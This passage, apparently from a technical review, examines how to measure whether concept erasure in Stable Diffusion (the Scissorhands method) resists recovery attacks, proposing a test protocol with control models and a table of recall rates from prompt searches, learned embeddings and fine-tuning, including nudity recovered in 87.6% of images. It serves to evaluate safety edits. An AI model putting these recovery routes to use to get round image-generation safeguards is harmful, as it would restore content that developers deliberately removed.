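Scissorhands is also difficult to measure because a classifier trained to separate the edited model's pictures from the original's may rely on any difference, including blur and broken shapes. A damaged model could then score as though it had forgotten the concept, even if its broken pictures still showed churches. Training the classifier to recognise churches in both good and damaged pictures would reduce this problem.

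The most valuable part of the paper is a control in which Sen Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned two models on pictures of flowers, leaving the desert rose out of the second model's pictures. When the first model completed about 55% of the steps, the second could finish the picture as a desert rose. When the first completed fewer, the second drew something more abstract. Finishing a picture from beyond the 55% point is therefore not evidence that a model remembers the concept, because a model that never learned it from those pictures can do the same.

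The 55% threshold comes from one flower and one prompt, so it may not apply to churches. The control also began as an ordinary Stable Diffusion model, so it may already have had some ability to generate desert roses. Still, Lu and colleagues gave the edited model 10% or 20% of the steps in their tests, well below the threshold. The safest approach is to plot recall against ψ for both the edited model and a control, and to measure resistance by the gap between the curves.

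### Seed likelihoods and benchmarks with several routes

One way to judge whether ordinary users might come across an erased concept by accident is to score how plausible a seed that recalls it is as random noise. The score used so far measures only the seed's overall length, so it can miss a faint outline of a church in the seed. Generating pictures from many ordinary seeds and counting how many show a church is more direct. If none do in 3,000 pictures, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000. Likelihood scores are still useful for rejecting seeds that are obviously not random noise.

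*M-ErasureBench* comes closest to a complete test because it applies prompts, learned embeddings and inverted seeds to the same edited models. It uses five wordings and 30 seeds for each of its ten classes, which gives 1,500 prompt-and-seed pairs for every method. It also runs its searched prompts on the unedited model, where they produce the concept 95.0% of the time, compared with 96.1% for plain prompts. A low score therefore can't be explained by the search having turned the prompts into nonsense.

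The benchmark's measure, the Concept Reproduction Rate, is an attack success rate (ASR), so it has the same limits as other ASRs. The benchmark has no control model that never learned the concept, which makes its results from inverted seeds hard to interpret. Averaging all its tests into a single score would also be a mistake, because someone needs only one working method that they can use to recall the concept.

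### A protocol for testing resistance

A fair comparison of erasure methods could follow these rules.

1. State who the attacker is and fix the budget. Someone with only a text box, someone who can insert embeddings and someone who can retrain the weights need separate results. Every model should get the same number of search steps and the same number of prompts.
2. Test several routes, including plain prompts, random tokens with the same budget, at least two prompt searches, learned embeddings, completion of another model's picture and further training.
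3. Score the inputs on new seeds. A tester who picks the best of many inputs and reports the result that made it look best will overstate recall, so the final pictures should play no part in the choice. Fixed-seed results can go in a separate row.
4. Report the highest result for each concept and type of attacker. An average over concepts could hide one that returns every time.
5. Train each method at several strengths and plot recall against image quality. Chatthee and colleagues do this for ordinary prompts. They measure quality both on everyday captions and on close relatives of the erased concept, such as Will Smith after erasing Barack Obama. For churches, the relatives could be mosques, castles and towers.
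6. Run every test on control models as well.

The controls matter most for a method like Scissorhands. Testing the unedited model gives the ASR when nothing has been erased. Testing a model that was deliberately damaged, with the same loss of image quality but no attempt to erase the concept, shows how far damage alone lowers the ASR. Suppose RECORD recalled churches in 98% of pictures from the unedited model, 60% from the damaged model and 9% from the edited one. Damage would then account for about 38 points of the drop, and the other 51 would need another explanation.

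A model that never learned the concept shows how much the test itself supplies. If a is the ASR, the share of the concept that the edited model kept is roughly

(a_edited − a_never) / (a_unedited − a_never)

The denominator shows whether the test is worth running. If inverted seeds produced churches 96% of the time on the unedited model and 94% of the time on a model trained without images of churches, the denominator would be only two points, and the test could show little about erasure.

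### What the protocol shows for Scissorhands

The table applies the protocol to Scissorhands on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the models from the AdvUnlearn study. Recall figures are percentages, and an empty cell means nobody has published a result. Van Gogh's style has no column because nobody tried to recall it from a Scissorhands model in these tests.

| | Church | Garbage truck | Parachute | Nudity |
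|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1.0 | 9.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Random tokens, same budget | | | | |
| Best prompt search, new seeds | 8.6 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 23.6 |
| Prompt search, fixed seeds | 6 | 2 | 24 | 7.0 |
| Learned embedding | 64.6 | 18.0 | 4.8 | 87.6 |
| Completing another model's picture | | | | |
| Further training | | | | |
| *Highest result from text alone* | 8.6 | 9.2 | 24 | 23.6 |
| *Highest result from any route* | 64.6 | 18.0 | 24 | 87.6 |
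| FID (unedited model: 16.70) | 68.02 | 67.76 | 55.18 | 128.53 |
| CLIP score (unedited model: 0.311) | 0.277 | 0.283 | 0.282 | 0.235 |
| Recall at several editing strengths | | | | |
| Control: unedited model, plain prompt | 98.8 | 93.4 | 84.0 | 87.6 |
| Control: unedited model, same searches | | | | |
| Control: equally damaged model | | | | |
| Control: model that never learned the concept | | | | |

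The table omits inverted seeds because that test can't be interpreted without the last control. The fixed-seed row uses a different classifier and counting rule, so its 24% for parachutes isn't strictly comparable with the 4.8% from embeddings. The 24% is still the highest figure reported for that model, and leaving it out would make Scissorhands look more resistant than the evidence supports.

The results in the nudity column come from a model that barely follows its prompts. Lee and colleagues' less damaged Scissorhands model would need a separate column, with 23.24% for a prompt search, a CLIP score of 0.309, and no result for learned embeddings.

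Filling some of the empty cells would take little computing time. The Scissorhands models for garbage trucks and parachutes produce badly damaged images, and nobody tried to remove churches from them, so they could serve as the damaged controls for churches. Testing each of the three object models on the other two objects would take six sets of RECORD searches, or roughly 155 hours on one graphics card. The test in which a model completes another model's pictures needs no search.

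The last row is the hardest to fill because retraining Stable Diffusion without churches would take around 150,000 GPU-hours for a single control. Researchers could instead train a much smaller image generator twice, once with a class of pictures and once without it, then apply Scissorhands to the model that saw the class and compare the two. The result might not carry over exactly to Stable Diffusion, but it would be the first direct comparison between an image generator edited with Scissorhands and one that never learned the concept.
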